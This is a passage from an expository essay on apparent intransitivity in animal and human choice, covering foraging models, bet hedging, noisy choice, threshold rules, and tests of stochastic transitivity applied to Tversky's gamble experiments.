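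Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging in a non-foraging task*, looked for a similar shift in people. In two online experiments, participants repeatedly chose between a sure 10 points and a gamble with a stated prize and probability. Some blocks of trials were poor, with mostly low chances of winning, and others were rich. When the same gamble appeared in both kinds of block, participants accepted it more often in the poor blocks. In the first experiment, participants who started with the poor block also accepted more gambles overall. In simulations, an agent that needs a minimum number of points to survive showed the same pattern, whereas an agent that maximises its average points should always be neutral about risk.

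The results do not establish the authors' conclusion that people maximise long-term fitness and not utility. The participants' choices were independent of one another, and a 50 per cent chance may simply look better among 40 per cent chances than among 60 per cent ones, an explanation the authors call intuitive. The shift could also be reproduced without taking into account the points participants had already accumulated, which should matter a great deal to an agent trying to reach a minimum. The experiments do show that an observer cannot safely combine choices made in rich and poor surroundings into one test of consistency.

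### Food that may vanish or return

In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) model a forager that maximises its long-term rate of food gain. Its choices can form a cycle even though its state does not change. According to the University of Bristol's summary of the research, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model assumes that the current options are a guide to what will be available in the near future and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle. A food that the forager leaves may disappear, and a better one may return while the forager is eating.

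Eating an item takes time that the forager could spend getting other food. If the forager gains γ units of food a minute on average, an item that yields e units and takes t minutes has a net value of e − γt. If the current menu gave no information about later ones, the forager would rank all foods by this value, and its choices would be transitive. They would also be transitive if the menu never changed, because the forager would keep eating whichever item had the highest yield per minute, e/t. Choices can become intransitive between these extremes, when the food the forager leaves may or may not still be there after it has eaten.

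The following example is an illustration and not a published model. It uses fixed times where the Bristol model uses probabilities.

| Food | Units of food | Minutes to eat | Minutes it stays if left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The forager eats one item at a time, always finishes it, and wants as much food as possible from each menu. Offered A and B, it should eat A first. This takes two minutes, so B is still there afterwards, and the total is 4 units. If it ate B first, A would be gone when it finished four minutes later, and the total would be 3. Offered B and C, it can eat only one, because each takes four minutes to eat and the other disappears before then. It should take B, for 3 units instead of 2. Offered C and A, it can again eat only one, because C disappears after a minute, before the forager could finish A. It should take C, for 2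 units instead of 1.

The forager therefore takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though it makes no mistakes, its hunger doesn't affect its choices, and each food always contains the same amount of energy. Adding an option can also reverse its choice. It takes C from {C, A}, but when B is also available, it does best to eat A and then B, for a total of 4. The University of Bristol gives the similar example of a property developer who renovates one house at a time. The developer might prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale, but buy A when house C is for sale too, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

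The inconsistency in this example depends on the handling times. If all three foods took two minutes to eat, a forager offered B and C would eat C first and still have time for B. It would then take C over A, A over B, and C over B, which is a consistent ranking.

The best choice also depends on what the forager can do with its spare time. If a new menu arrives every ten minutes whatever the forager does, getting the most from each menu also gives it the highest rate of gain. But if it could move to a new menu as soon as it finished eating, it would do better to take B from {A, B}, because B alone would yield 3 units in four minutes, a faster rate than the 4 units in six minutes from A followed by B. An observer who doesn't know how soon the next menu will arrive cannot tell which choice is best.

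### Choosing between plans

One can accept all these calculations and still deny that the forager's preferences are inconsistent, as the economist Herbert Gintis did with the 2014 model. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), he praised the paper but said there was "nothing anomalous or even surprising" about its results. He argued that the choices appear to violate transitivity only because there are really more than three options, and that the modeller should describe the options in a way that includes their chances of appearing and disappearing.

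In the vanishing-food example, the forager is really choosing between plans. From {A, B} it can have A then B, or B alone. From {B, C} it can have B alone or C alone, and from {C, A} it can have C alone or A alone. Their totals are:

| Plan | Units of food |
|---|---|
| A then B | 4 |
| B alone | 3 |
| C alone | 2 |
| A alone | 1 |

The forager always takes the higher plan in this table. Its preferences over plans are complete and transitive, and total food is its utility function. The cycle appeared because the observer used "A" for both the start of the best plan and the whole of the worst one.

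The same description works for the forager that insures itself. "Try A, and go to C if still hungry" gives it an 84 per cent chance of survival, while "try A, and go to B if still hungry" gives it 54 per cent. These are different plans, although both begin with a visit to A, and the first is possible only when C is available.

Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, defend this reply more generally. They argue that cases in which selection seems to have directly favoured violations of the axioms do not undermine the idea that selection maximises fitness. Often one can redescribe the behaviour so that it violates no axiom. In other cases, they argue, the situation has no adaptive solution. For example, one can imagine three inherited feeding habits, where the first displaces the second when the second is common, the second displaces the third in the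 same way, and the third displaces the first. No habit is best overall, so there is no maximum that an animal's choices could fail to reach.

The redescription is correct for the three Bristol models, because the plans differ in their consequences for survival or food intake. Kacelnik's inference therefore holds if f applies to plans rather than to single foods. But biologists usually observe which food an animal takes and seldom the plan behind it, so they can't treat a cycle in those choices as proof of a mistake.

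### What the test still rules out

Redescribing options needs a limit, as it did in the example of the fruits labelled by day. An editors' note to Allen (2006), a chapter on how animals infer transitive relationships, records Kacelnik's worry that transitivity rules out very little once preferences may depend on state or context. In the extreme case, each option is a complete history of everything that happens to the agent, an idea that also appears in arguments about artificial agents.

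The Bristol models allow much less freedom than this. Once the observer fixes the quantity that the forager maximises and measures how long each food lasts, the models rule out many choices. The forager in the example must not take C from {B, C}, because C is worth less than B and starting with it leaves no time for anything else. Its choices should also change predictably when the circumstances change.

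Suppose the experimenter shortens B's stay from three minutes to one. The forager can no longer eat A and then B, so it should take B from {A, B}. Its other two choices, B over C and C over A, should stay the same, so the cycle would disappear. If the forager kept taking A from {A, B} after plenty of experience with the shorter stay, planning would not explain its behaviour.

There is a similar test for insurance. In the two-day example, the forager takes B from {A, B} because it expects to find only A and B the next day. If all three sources were available on day two whatever the menu on day one, its best first choice from {A, B} would be A, and it would rank A over C and C over B from every menu. If an animal's choices formed a cycle when each menu lasted for days, but not when the next day's menu was the same regardless of the current one, that would be good evidence for the Bristol explanation.

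These tests also add choices that were missing from the original observations. The three pairs of foods never offer a choice between eating A then B and eating A alone, or between eating B alone and eating A alone, so they cannot reveal a cycle among the four plans. An experimenter can create the choice between B alone and A alone by removing the other food as soon as the forager starts to eat. A forager that wants the most food should then take B, even though it chose A when B remained available.

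The preferences in the 2014 model hold only if the animal has certain beliefs about what will be available later, as the forum post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* points out. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist who has found that a slime mould's food choices depend on irrelevant alternatives, suggested to Nature News that researchers could train animals on foods with different probabilities of disappearing and reappearing. They could then check whether the animals' choices follow from the expectations created by the training.

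### Rules that evolved elsewhere

Latty also pointed out that animals rarely have all their options in front of them at once. In the wild, a forager that finds food usually has to decide whether to eat it or keep looking. Some apparently irrational choices could come from a rule that works well for such decisions but badly when an experimenter presents two dishes side by side.

In their review *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) argue that selection acts on the reproductive success a rule produces. Rules that do equally well where they evolved may perform differently in a new environment, so a bad decision in the laboratory may be a side effect of a good rule. This differs from the plan explanation because the animal's choice in the laboratory is worse than the alternative. Suppose a forager takes A from {A, B} because B would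 normally remain available. If the experimenter then removes B, the forager gets 1 unit of food instead of the 3 it could have had from B.

The difficulty is that one can invent a past environment to suit almost any behaviour. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (Halpern and Seeman, 2016) examines a case where the researchers did specify the environment. In state-dependent valuation, an animal values a food source according to how hungry it was when it learned about the source. Starlings, for instance, have preferred a source that fed them when they were hungry to one that delivered food sooner. Researchers have reported similar behaviour in fish and desert locusts.

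This is harder to justify than the diner's preferences, which changed as she ate. An animal that prefers the slower source is in one state when it chooses, and the two sources differ partly in the animal's condition at some earlier time. In 2012 McNamara, Trimmer and Houston offered an adaptive explanation. They described a mechanism that uses an animal's internal state to choose between a risky action and a safe one in an abstract environment. The mechanism could produce behaviour like the starlings' and still give good results, so natural selection might favour it.

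Halpern and Seeman use the same environment as McNamara and his co-authors but propose a different mechanism, based on limits on how much the animal can compute. They argue that their mechanism is much simpler and report that it performs better in that environment. If so, good performance there cannot explain why state-dependent valuation evolved, because a simpler mechanism would have done better.

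Even so, real environments may contain features that favour state-dependent valuation, or the mechanism may be a by-product of something else that animals need. But to show that selection favoured a rule, one has to compare it with the other rules that the animal could plausibly have evolved, in an environment like the one where the animal lived. The three models of inconsistent choice don't require a comparison between rules, because they calculate the best possible strategy, which no simpler rule could beat in the same environment. They prove that a perfect maximiser can choose inconsistently, but not that real animals do so for the same reason.

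### Why selection need not maximise average offspring

Once we describe the options as plans, the Bristol foragers are ordinary maximisers, each doing as well as it can for itself. But when all the members of a population have good and bad years together, natural selection can favour individuals that don't maximise their own expected number of offspring.

Suppose an animal breeds once and then dies, and that wet and dry years are equally likely. It must choose between two ways of breeding before it knows the weather. Option X gives four surviving offspring in a wet year and none in a dry year, and option Y gives the reverse, so both average two offspring.

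A lineage whose members all choose X multiplies by four in every wet year and disappears in the first dry one. Its chance of lasting ten years is 1 in 1,024. A lineage that always chooses Y multiplies by four in every dry year and disappears in the first wet one. But if each member of a large lineage chooses X or Y at random with equal probability, about half will choose the right option whatever the weather and have four offspring each, so the lineage roughly doubles every year.

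After ten years, the expected number of descendants per founder is 1,024 in all three lineages. For a founder whose line always chooses X, this average combines a 1-in-1,024 chance of 1,048,576 descendants with near certainty of none. Both pure types eventually die out. Coin-tossers can also die out by chance while there are few of them. A line that starts with a single coin-tosser has about a 54 per cent chance of dying out, but with ten founders the chance that all their lines die out is only about 0.2 per cent.

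The average yearly growth rate doesn't predict this because growth is multiplicative, and no number of good years can make up for multiplying by zero. The geometric mean does better. Over two years, it is the square root of the product of the two growth factors. One wet and one dry year give √(4 × 0) = 0 for a lineage that always chooses X and √(2 × 2) = 2 for the coin-tossers. As Shpak and Proulx (2007) explain, when the environment varies between generations, geometric mean fitness is the best predictor of whether a version of a gene eventually spreads to the whole population or disappears. Biologists call it bet hedging when organisms spread their reproductive risk to reduce fluctuations in growth.

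### The conflict with expected utility

An individual that cares only about its own offspring has no reason to toss the coin, even though only the coin-tossing lineage survives. Whether the individual chooses X, chooses Y or tosses a coin, it has an even chance of four offspring or none. All three options therefore have the same expected utility, ½u(4) + ½u(0), whatever utility u it assigns to numbers of offspring.

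This indifference becomes a preference for the losing strategy if X instead gives five offspring in a wet year and Y gives three in a dry one.

| Strategy | Individual's chances | Lineage's growth, wet / dry | Average growth | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 50% five, 50% none | 5 / 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Always Y | 50% three, 50% none | 0 / 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 25% five, 25% three, 50% none | 2.5 / 1.5 | 2 | about 1.94 |

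An individual that prefers more offspring to fewer should choose X over the coin toss, since the chance of having none is the same and X replaces the chance of three with a further chance of five. But a lineage that always chooses X dies out in the first dry year. No utility function over an individual's own offspring can rank the coin toss above both options, because the coin toss's expected utility is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the higher one.

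William Cooper and Robert Kaplan described this as adaptive coin-flipping in 1982. The economist Arthur Robson later showed in a more general model that the conflict depends on whether the same chance events affect all individuals. If the weather varied independently for each animal, about half the members of a large lineage would succeed every year even if they all chose X. Maximising expected offspring would then be the right rule. With X at five offspring, the lineage would grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year, faster than the coin-tossers. When all the animals have the same weather, two gambles that look identical to an individual can affect its lineage very differently.

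The coin toss violates the independence axiom but not transitivity. Independence requires an agent that is indifferent between X and Y to be indifferent between either of them and an even chance of the two, but selection favours the even chance. Transitivity holds because whole strategies can be ranked by their geometric mean fitness, and a numerical ranking is always transitive. The ranking applies to lineages, however, so an individual that follows the best strategy may look inconsistent to an observer who considers only its own offspring.

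Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, draw a different conclusion from multiplicative growth. They begin with herders in northern Kenya, who keep camels as well as goats although goat herds grow three times as fast. Households with mixed herds of mostly camels have nearly a 70 per cent chance of persisting in the long term, compared with 0.4 per cent for those with only goats. A severe shortage in one year can end a household, however plentiful the other years are.

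Price and Jones argue that selection deals with this in two steps. Animals and people evolve to value food and other goods by their effects on survival and fertility, and then give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. The second step is needed because the values alone don't reflect how conditions vary over time. In their model, the best weights are always pessimistic, but their exact size depends on the gambles the organism faces.

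Economists call this kind of preference rank-dependent. The agent ranks a gamble's outcomes from best to worst and replaces the chance θ of getting at least a given outcome with a weight w(θ). The agent is pessimistic if w(θ) is never greater than θ. These preferences can be complete, transitive and continuous but violate independence. They can also fit Gustafsson's example of someone choosing between chances of $1 million and $3 million. Suppose this person assigns a value of 0 to getting nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2.2 to $3 million, and gives chances of a third, a half and two thirds weights of 0.28, 0.40 and 0.55. They then prefer a certain $1 million, worth 1, to an even chance of $3 million, worth 0.88. But they prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million, worth about 0.62, to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, worth 0.55.

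But pessimism cannot explain the coin-tosser's behaviour. When X gives five offspring and Y gives three, an individual that chooses X does at least as well at every rank of outcome as one that tosses a coin, so any rank-dependent agent that wants more offspring chooses X. The individual's gamble doesn't include the weather shared by the whole lineage, so reweighting that gamble can't account for it.

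Other individuals' choices do matter when fitness is measured relative to the population. Suppose that four offspring are at stake under both options, and that a fraction p of a large population chooses X. In a wet year, the population grows by a factor of 4p, so an X-chooser's four offspring make a relative contribution of 4/(4p) = 1/p. In a dry year, an X-chooser contributes nothing. Its expected relative contribution is therefore 1/(2p), and a Y-chooser's is 1/(2(1 − p)). If 80 per cent of the population chooses X, these values are 0.625 and 2.5, so an individual does better to choose Y. When the population is evenly split, both are 1 and neither option is better. An individual that maximises its expected relative contribution is an ordinary maximiser, but the value of X to it depends on what the others choose, just as the value of A to the Bristol foragers depended on the rest of the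 menu.

The coin-tosser also complicates the test for indifference described earlier, in which an observer slightly improves one option and checks whether the animal still chooses each option half the time. Suppose each option yields four offspring in the kind of year that suits it and none in the other. If a proportion p of a lineage chooses X, one wet and one dry year multiply the lineage's size by 4p × 4(1 − p), which is highest when p is a half. Raising X's yield from four to five changes this to 5p × 4(1 − p), which is still highest at a half. A perfectly adapted animal would therefore keep choosing each option half the time, and the observer would conclude that it had never ranked them.

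## Why choices between near-equal options are inconsistent

Unlike the Bristol foragers and the coin-tossing lineages, real animals and people make mistakes, most often when the options are close. Two options are near-equal if the difference in their values is small compared with the noise in the agent's comparison, or with the smallest difference the agent takes into account. Choices between such options can look inconsistent because the agent makes random errors, ignores small differences, has no settled way to weigh options that differ in kind, or changes its ranking from one choice to the next.

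### Random error

An independent-noise utility model gives each option a fixed utility, adds independent random error to it at each choice, and has the agent choose the option with the higher total. In the logistic version, the chance that the agent chooses the better of two options is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their utilities divided by the scale of the noise. This chance is 73 per cent when d is 1, 88 per cent when d is 2 and 98 per cent when d is 4.

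Suppose a forager values berries one unit of noise above seeds, and seeds one unit above grubs. It picks the better food with probability 0.73 in each of these close pairs, and with probability 0.88 when choosing between berries and grubs, which are two units apart. If it makes each of the three choices once, they form a cycle when it gets both close pairs right and the wide pair wrong (0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4 per cent), or both close pairs wrong and the wide pair right (0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, also about 6.4 per cent). About 13 per cent of such triples are therefore cyclic.

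| Gaps between the three options, in units of noise | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 0 | 25% |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 1 | 21% |
| 1, 1 and 2 | 13% |
| 2, 2 and 4 | 3% |
| 4, 4 and 8 | under 0.1% |

With equal options, all eight patterns of choice are equally likely, and two of them are cycles.

Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, found that people's choices were less consistent when the options were closer in appeal. They showed people every pair from a set of seven pictures and asked which evoked more positive feelings. When the pictures ranged from very pleasant to very unpleasant, their measure of intransitivity was 2.8 per cent in one group and zero in another. For pictures closer in appeal, it was 4.4 per cent. The difference was much larger among mice choosing between drinks.

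The noisy forager's choices can form a cycle by chance even though its preferences are transitive, if preferring an option means taking it more than half the time. It takes the better of any two foods more than half the time, so its majority choices become transitive once the observer has recorded enough of them. With gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, recording one choice per pair gives a cycle 21 per cent of the time, while taking the majority of 21 choices per pair gives one about 2.4 per cent of the time. If the options are exactly equal, the chance of a cycle stays at 25 per cent for any odd number of choices per pair.

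In the logistic model, noise is also exactly as likely to produce a cycle from berries to seeds to grubs as the reverse cycle, however much the options differ in value. If one direction consistently occurs much more often than the other, the observer should look for another explanation.

Counting cycles is a poor way to measure how often an agent errs. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an agent that ranks the numbers from 0 to 101 but reverses one pair. Reversing 0 and 2 creates one cycle, while reversing 0 and 101 creates 100, because every number in between completes one. Reversing two neighbours creates no cycle, only a slightly different ranking.

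### What the errors cost

The expected loss from a noisy choice is the gap between the options multiplied by the chance of choosing the worse one. In the logistic model, this is d/(1 + e^d), where d is the gap measured in units of noise. When the gap is 0.1, the agent chooses the worse option almost half the time but loses only 0.05 units on average. When the gap is 4, each error loses 4 units, but errors are rare, so the average loss is 0.07. The average loss peaks at 0.28, when the gap is about 1.28, and approaches zero as the gap shrinks to zero.

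If utility here measures fitness, natural selection acts only weakly against errors between near-equal options. If a mutation halved the noise, the animal would gain 0.15 units per choice at a gap of 1, but only 0.0025 units, about a sixtieth as much, at a gap of 0.1.

Greater precision also takes more energy. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, estimates that the brain uses about 400 of the 2,000 kilocalories that a person eats in a day. A brain with ten times the precision and capacity would need another 3,600 if its energy use rose in proportion. A person with such a brain might always pick the best chocolate bar, but would have to eat nearly three times as much to survive. Proportionality is a crude assumption, but the argument holds as long as energy use rises with precision while the added benefit shrinks. Natural selection should then produce brains that are not perfectly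 consistent, and their remaining errors should be concentrated among near-equal options.

### Differences too small to count

An agent can also ignore small differences between options. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described such preferences, which he called semiorders. The agent prefers one option to another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold, and is otherwise indifferent. A coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two is an example. Indifference can be intransitive in a semiorder, but strict preferences never form a cycle, because if A beats B and B beats C, each by more than the threshold, A must beat C by more than twice the threshold.

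Cycles become possible when the agent uses another attribute to decide the cases that fall below the threshold. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer therefore ignores differences of up to three IQ points and hires the more experienced candidate instead. Suppose there are three applicants:

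| Applicant | IQ score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 118 | 6 |
| Y | 121 | 4 |
| Z | 124 | 2 |

The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of their experience, but prefers Z to X because the small differences ignored in the first two choices add up to six points, which is too large a difference to ignore. The employer makes no random errors and would form the same cycle every time.

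People can be inconsistent in a similar way when they spend money in stages. Tversky imagines a customer who intends to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The customer adds power steering because the difference between $2,089 and $2,167 seems negligible, then a radio for another $47 and power brakes for $64. After further additions the car costs $2,593, but the customer would not have paid $504 for all the extras together.

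An agent whose pairwise preferences form a cycle may still choose sensibly from a larger menu. Sulis and Khan (2023), in *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, give the example of someone who chooses ice cream by taste unless one flavour causes much more acid reflux than the other. This person prefers double-fudge chocolate to double chocolate, double chocolate to plain chocolate, plain chocolate to pistachio, and pistachio to double-fudge. When offered double-fudge, plain chocolate and pistachio together, they choose plain chocolate as a compromise between taste and reflux. In Rabinowicz's terms, such a cycle could be benign.

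### Tversky's gambles

Tversky tested whether people use thresholds by designing gambles in which a threshold rule would produce cycles. Each gamble offered a prize if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
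| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as areas of the disc, so neighbouring chances were harder to compare than neighbouring prizes. Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of one twenty-fourth in the chance of winning and choose the gamble with the larger prize, but to choose the gamble with the better chance when the chances were far apart.

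He first tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates. Eight mostly chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but preferred e to a, and he invited these eight to the main experiment. Once a week for five weeks, they chose between the gambles in each pair, for a total of 20 choices per pair, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Each student knew that one choice, picked at random, would determine their pay for the session.

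One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. For six of the eight students, the majority choices formed cycles. All the cycles ran in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random error should have produced both directions equally often. In an interview afterwards, one student described the threshold rule almost exactly, but said he did not think it would make his choices intransitive.

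The effect depended on how much the gambles differed. In another group of 36 students, 13 met the selection criterion with these gambles. Only six did so when Tversky doubled the differences between the chances of winning, and eight when he reduced the differences between the prizes. Larger differences in the chances of winning are harder to ignore, and the students had less reason to choose a gamble for a prize that was only ten cents larger.

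In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected participants, 15 out of 36, and spaced the scores to suit each one's apparent threshold. About 31 per cent of their triples were cyclic, close to the 30 per cent expected under the threshold rule and well above the 20 per cent expected from noisy but transitive choices. None of the students had noticed their cycles. One, when shown his, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but thought the rule reasonable once Tversky had explained it. People rarely discover such cycles because someone who has rejected X for Y and then Y for Z seldom goes back to compare Z with X.

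### Comparing one attribute at a time

An agent can add up the merits of each option separately and compare the totals, which always gives transitive choices. Or it can compare the options attribute by attribute, decide how much each difference matters, and add up the results. Ignoring differences below a threshold is an extreme case of the second method. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitive choices only if every difference counts in proportion to its size.

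In the example of the Christmas ornaments, the buyer's choices can still form a cycle when the buyer notices every difference. Box X scores 2, 0 and 1 for its red, blue and green balls, Y scores 1, 2 and 0, and Z scores 0, 1 and 2. Suppose that a difference of 2 counts four times as much as a difference of 1. Compared with Y, X gains 1 for the red balls and 1 for the green, but loses 4 for the blue. The buyer therefore takes Y over X and, by the same arithmetic, Z over Y and X over Z.

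Comparisons can produce cycles among gambles too. Take three gambles with equally likely prizes: P pays $2, $4 or $9, Q pays $1, $6 or $8, and R pays $3, $5 or $7. All three average $5. If the gambles are played independently, P has a five-in-nine chance of paying more than Q, Q has the same chance of paying more than R, and R has the same chance of paying more than P. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more therefore has cyclic preferences. Sulis and Khan report that Butler and Pogrebna experimentally tested a paradox of this kind, first described by Steinhaus and Trybula, and concluded that the cycles they observed came from intransitive preferences, not noise.

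Tversky defended attribute-by-attribute comparison as an approximation. It is easier to judge how far two candidates differ in intelligence than to combine intelligence and emotional stability into a single score. The shortcut may usually lead to the same choice as a full evaluation, and it goes wrong mainly when someone arranges the options to exploit it, as Tversky did. This defence is good when the options in a cycle are nearly equal, as in his gambles, where the best and worst differ by 37 cents in average winnings. It is weaker for the car buyer, who can spend $504 before noticing.

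### Options that differ in kind

Suppose a traveller picks a week in Paris over a week in Rome half the time. The two trips may have nearly the same value, or the traveller may have no settled way to compare them. Adding a small bonus to one trip can help distinguish between these explanations, as the extra berry did in the forager's case.

The traveller might choose a Paris trip with $20 in cash over the same trip without it 95 per cent of the time. If Paris and Rome have equal utilities and the noise is the same for every trip, then Paris with $20 should also beat Rome 95 per cent of the time. But the traveller may well choose it only 55 per cent of the time, which suggests that Paris and Rome are hard to compare rather than near-equal. The logistic model can explain this only if comparing the two cities is about 15 times as noisy as comparing the two Paris trips.

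If the traveller always takes the bonus but tosses a coin separately for each choice between the cities, a quarter of triples will be cyclic. The traveller always chooses Paris with $20 over Paris alone, chooses Paris alone over Rome half the time, and chooses Rome over Paris with $20 half the time. The cycles all run in this direction because the opposite cycle would require the traveller to refuse the $20.

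The calculation showing that errors lose little value also fails here, because it assumed that the options differ little in value. A person who wavers between two careers may have a great deal at stake, and an even split in their choices is no evidence that the stakes are small.

### A ranking that changes

Another explanation for the traveller's choices is that the traveller prefers Paris on some days, with or without the bonus, and Rome on others. Each day's ranking is complete and transitive. This is a mixture model, which draws each choice from one of several rankings.

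A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle in majority choices even though no single ranking contains one. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who regularly asks his supervisor to choose between two of three meeting places, which are the alumni centre, the business library and the coffee shop. She always chooses the nearer one. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so her ranking depends on the day.

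| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

Someone might prefer the alumni centre to the library on two days out of three, the library to the coffee shop on two out of three, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre on two out of three. Her majority choices would then form a cycle, as would the majority votes of three people who each held one of her rankings from three such days. Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785.

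The supervisor's preferences changed, as the diner's did while she ate, but here the observer does not know that the supervisor's state has changed. A slight shift in hunger or mood can reorder options that are close in value without changing the order of options that are far apart.

### What each explanation allows

Researchers use several conditions to decide what kind of process produces noisy choices. Suppose an agent takes A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to take A over C at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to take A over C at least as often as the smaller of the rates for A over B and B over C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to do so at least as often as the larger of those rates.

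The triangle inequality requires the rate of choosing A over B, plus the rate for B over C, minus the rate for A over C, to be no more than 100 per cent. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate it with another supervisor, who takes A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time. If he had a transitive ranking at every moment, he could put C above A only when he also put B above A or C above B. Each of those happens 10 per cent of the time, so he would have to take A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. No mixture of transitive rankings can therefore produce his choices, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

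| A over B, B over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 60% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| 90%, 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The table gives the lowest rate of choosing A over C that each condition allows. The triangle inequality is more lenient than weak stochastic transitivity when the rates for A over B and B over C are close to half, and stricter when they are high.

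| Source of inconsistency | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, equal for all options | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Paris and Rome with a small bonus | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| Mixture of transitive rankings | can fail | can fail | can fail | holds |
| Threshold rule | can fail | can fail | can fail | can fail |

The table applies to an agent's underlying rates of choice. In a small sample, chance alone can make any of these conditions appear to fail. If independent noise is greater for some options than for others, strong stochastic transitivity can fail, but weak stochastic transitivity still holds.

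The term "random utility" is confusing because authors use it in two ways. Some, including Glimcher, use it for models in which noise blurs otherwise stable values. Others use it for any model in which utilities vary at random, including mixtures. Random utility implies weak stochastic transitivity if the noise is independent, but mixtures can violate it, as the supervisor's choices show.

### The gambles reanalysed

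Tversky took violations of weak stochastic transitivity as evidence that people's preferences were intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues object that a mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the same violations. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) likewise trace the controversy to an analysis that did not allow participants to have different true preference orders.

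Tversky also judged his results against a standard distribution that does not apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities and the data violate them. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis with the correct distribution and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was statistically significant. The correction had little influence. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

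Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to the eight students. One student chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent, and e over a 85 per cent. These rates add up to 215 per cent, while a mixture of rankings allows at most 200. But with only 20 choices per pair, such an excess could easily be chance, and the full test gave a p-value of 0.34. Six students broke the inequality at least once, but only one did so significantly at the 5 per cent level, and another was borderline.

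Next they repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a second set with equal average winnings, and a third with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Only two of the 54 sets of choices broke the triangle inequality significantly, fewer than expected from false alarms alone. But both came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01. Two such results are unlikely to come from one student by chance, so this student may have followed a cyclic rule.

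Someone can pass the test without having transitive preferences. Suppose a person follows a cyclic rule but errs on a third of choices, so they choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. These rates only just satisfy the triangle inequality, as the supervisor's do. A cyclic rule with more errors passes easily. In simulations, the test detected about 77 per cent of the violations that Regenwetter and colleagues generated, but they drew these at random from all possible violations, so we cannot infer from this figure how often the test would catch a mild threshold rule.

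Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that this approach assumes a person draws afresh from the mixture at each choice. Under that assumption, someone with the supervisor's three rankings completes the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in 8 rounds out of 27, or about 30 per cent. Someone who follows a cyclic rule with a one-third error rate completes it equally often, and no amount of data on these three choices could tell the two people apart. If rankings instead last for a whole session, a person with a mixture should produce no cycles within a session, apart from errors, while a person with a cyclic rule should repeat the same cycle. An experimenter can test for this difference by presenting every pair more than once per session and comparing whole patterns of choice.

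Researchers still disagree about whether these inconsistencies come from cyclic preferences or from a mixture of rankings. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a simplified version of Tversky's attribute-by-attribute model to six replications of his experiment. The model fitted most individuals well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. A mixture could also explain the violations, but only with the right combination of rankings for each person, whereas the attribute model predicts which pairs should reverse. Tversky's experiments remain good evidence that some people use threshold rules, partly because one student described the rule he used. They are weaker evidence that such rules make anyone's preferences cyclic, and they cannot show how common cyclic preferences are, because Tversky selected the people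 most likely to show them. Researchers have since fitted mixtures to the choices of language models too.

### How a third option blurs two close ones

Independent noise has the same size whatever else is on the menu. Glimcher argues that noise in the brain has larger effects when the menu is richer, because neurons represent the value of an option relative to the others. In the visual system, a neuron's response to one part of an image depends partly on the brightness of the rest. Researchers call this divisive normalisation, and Glimcher proposes that the brain treats value in a similar way:

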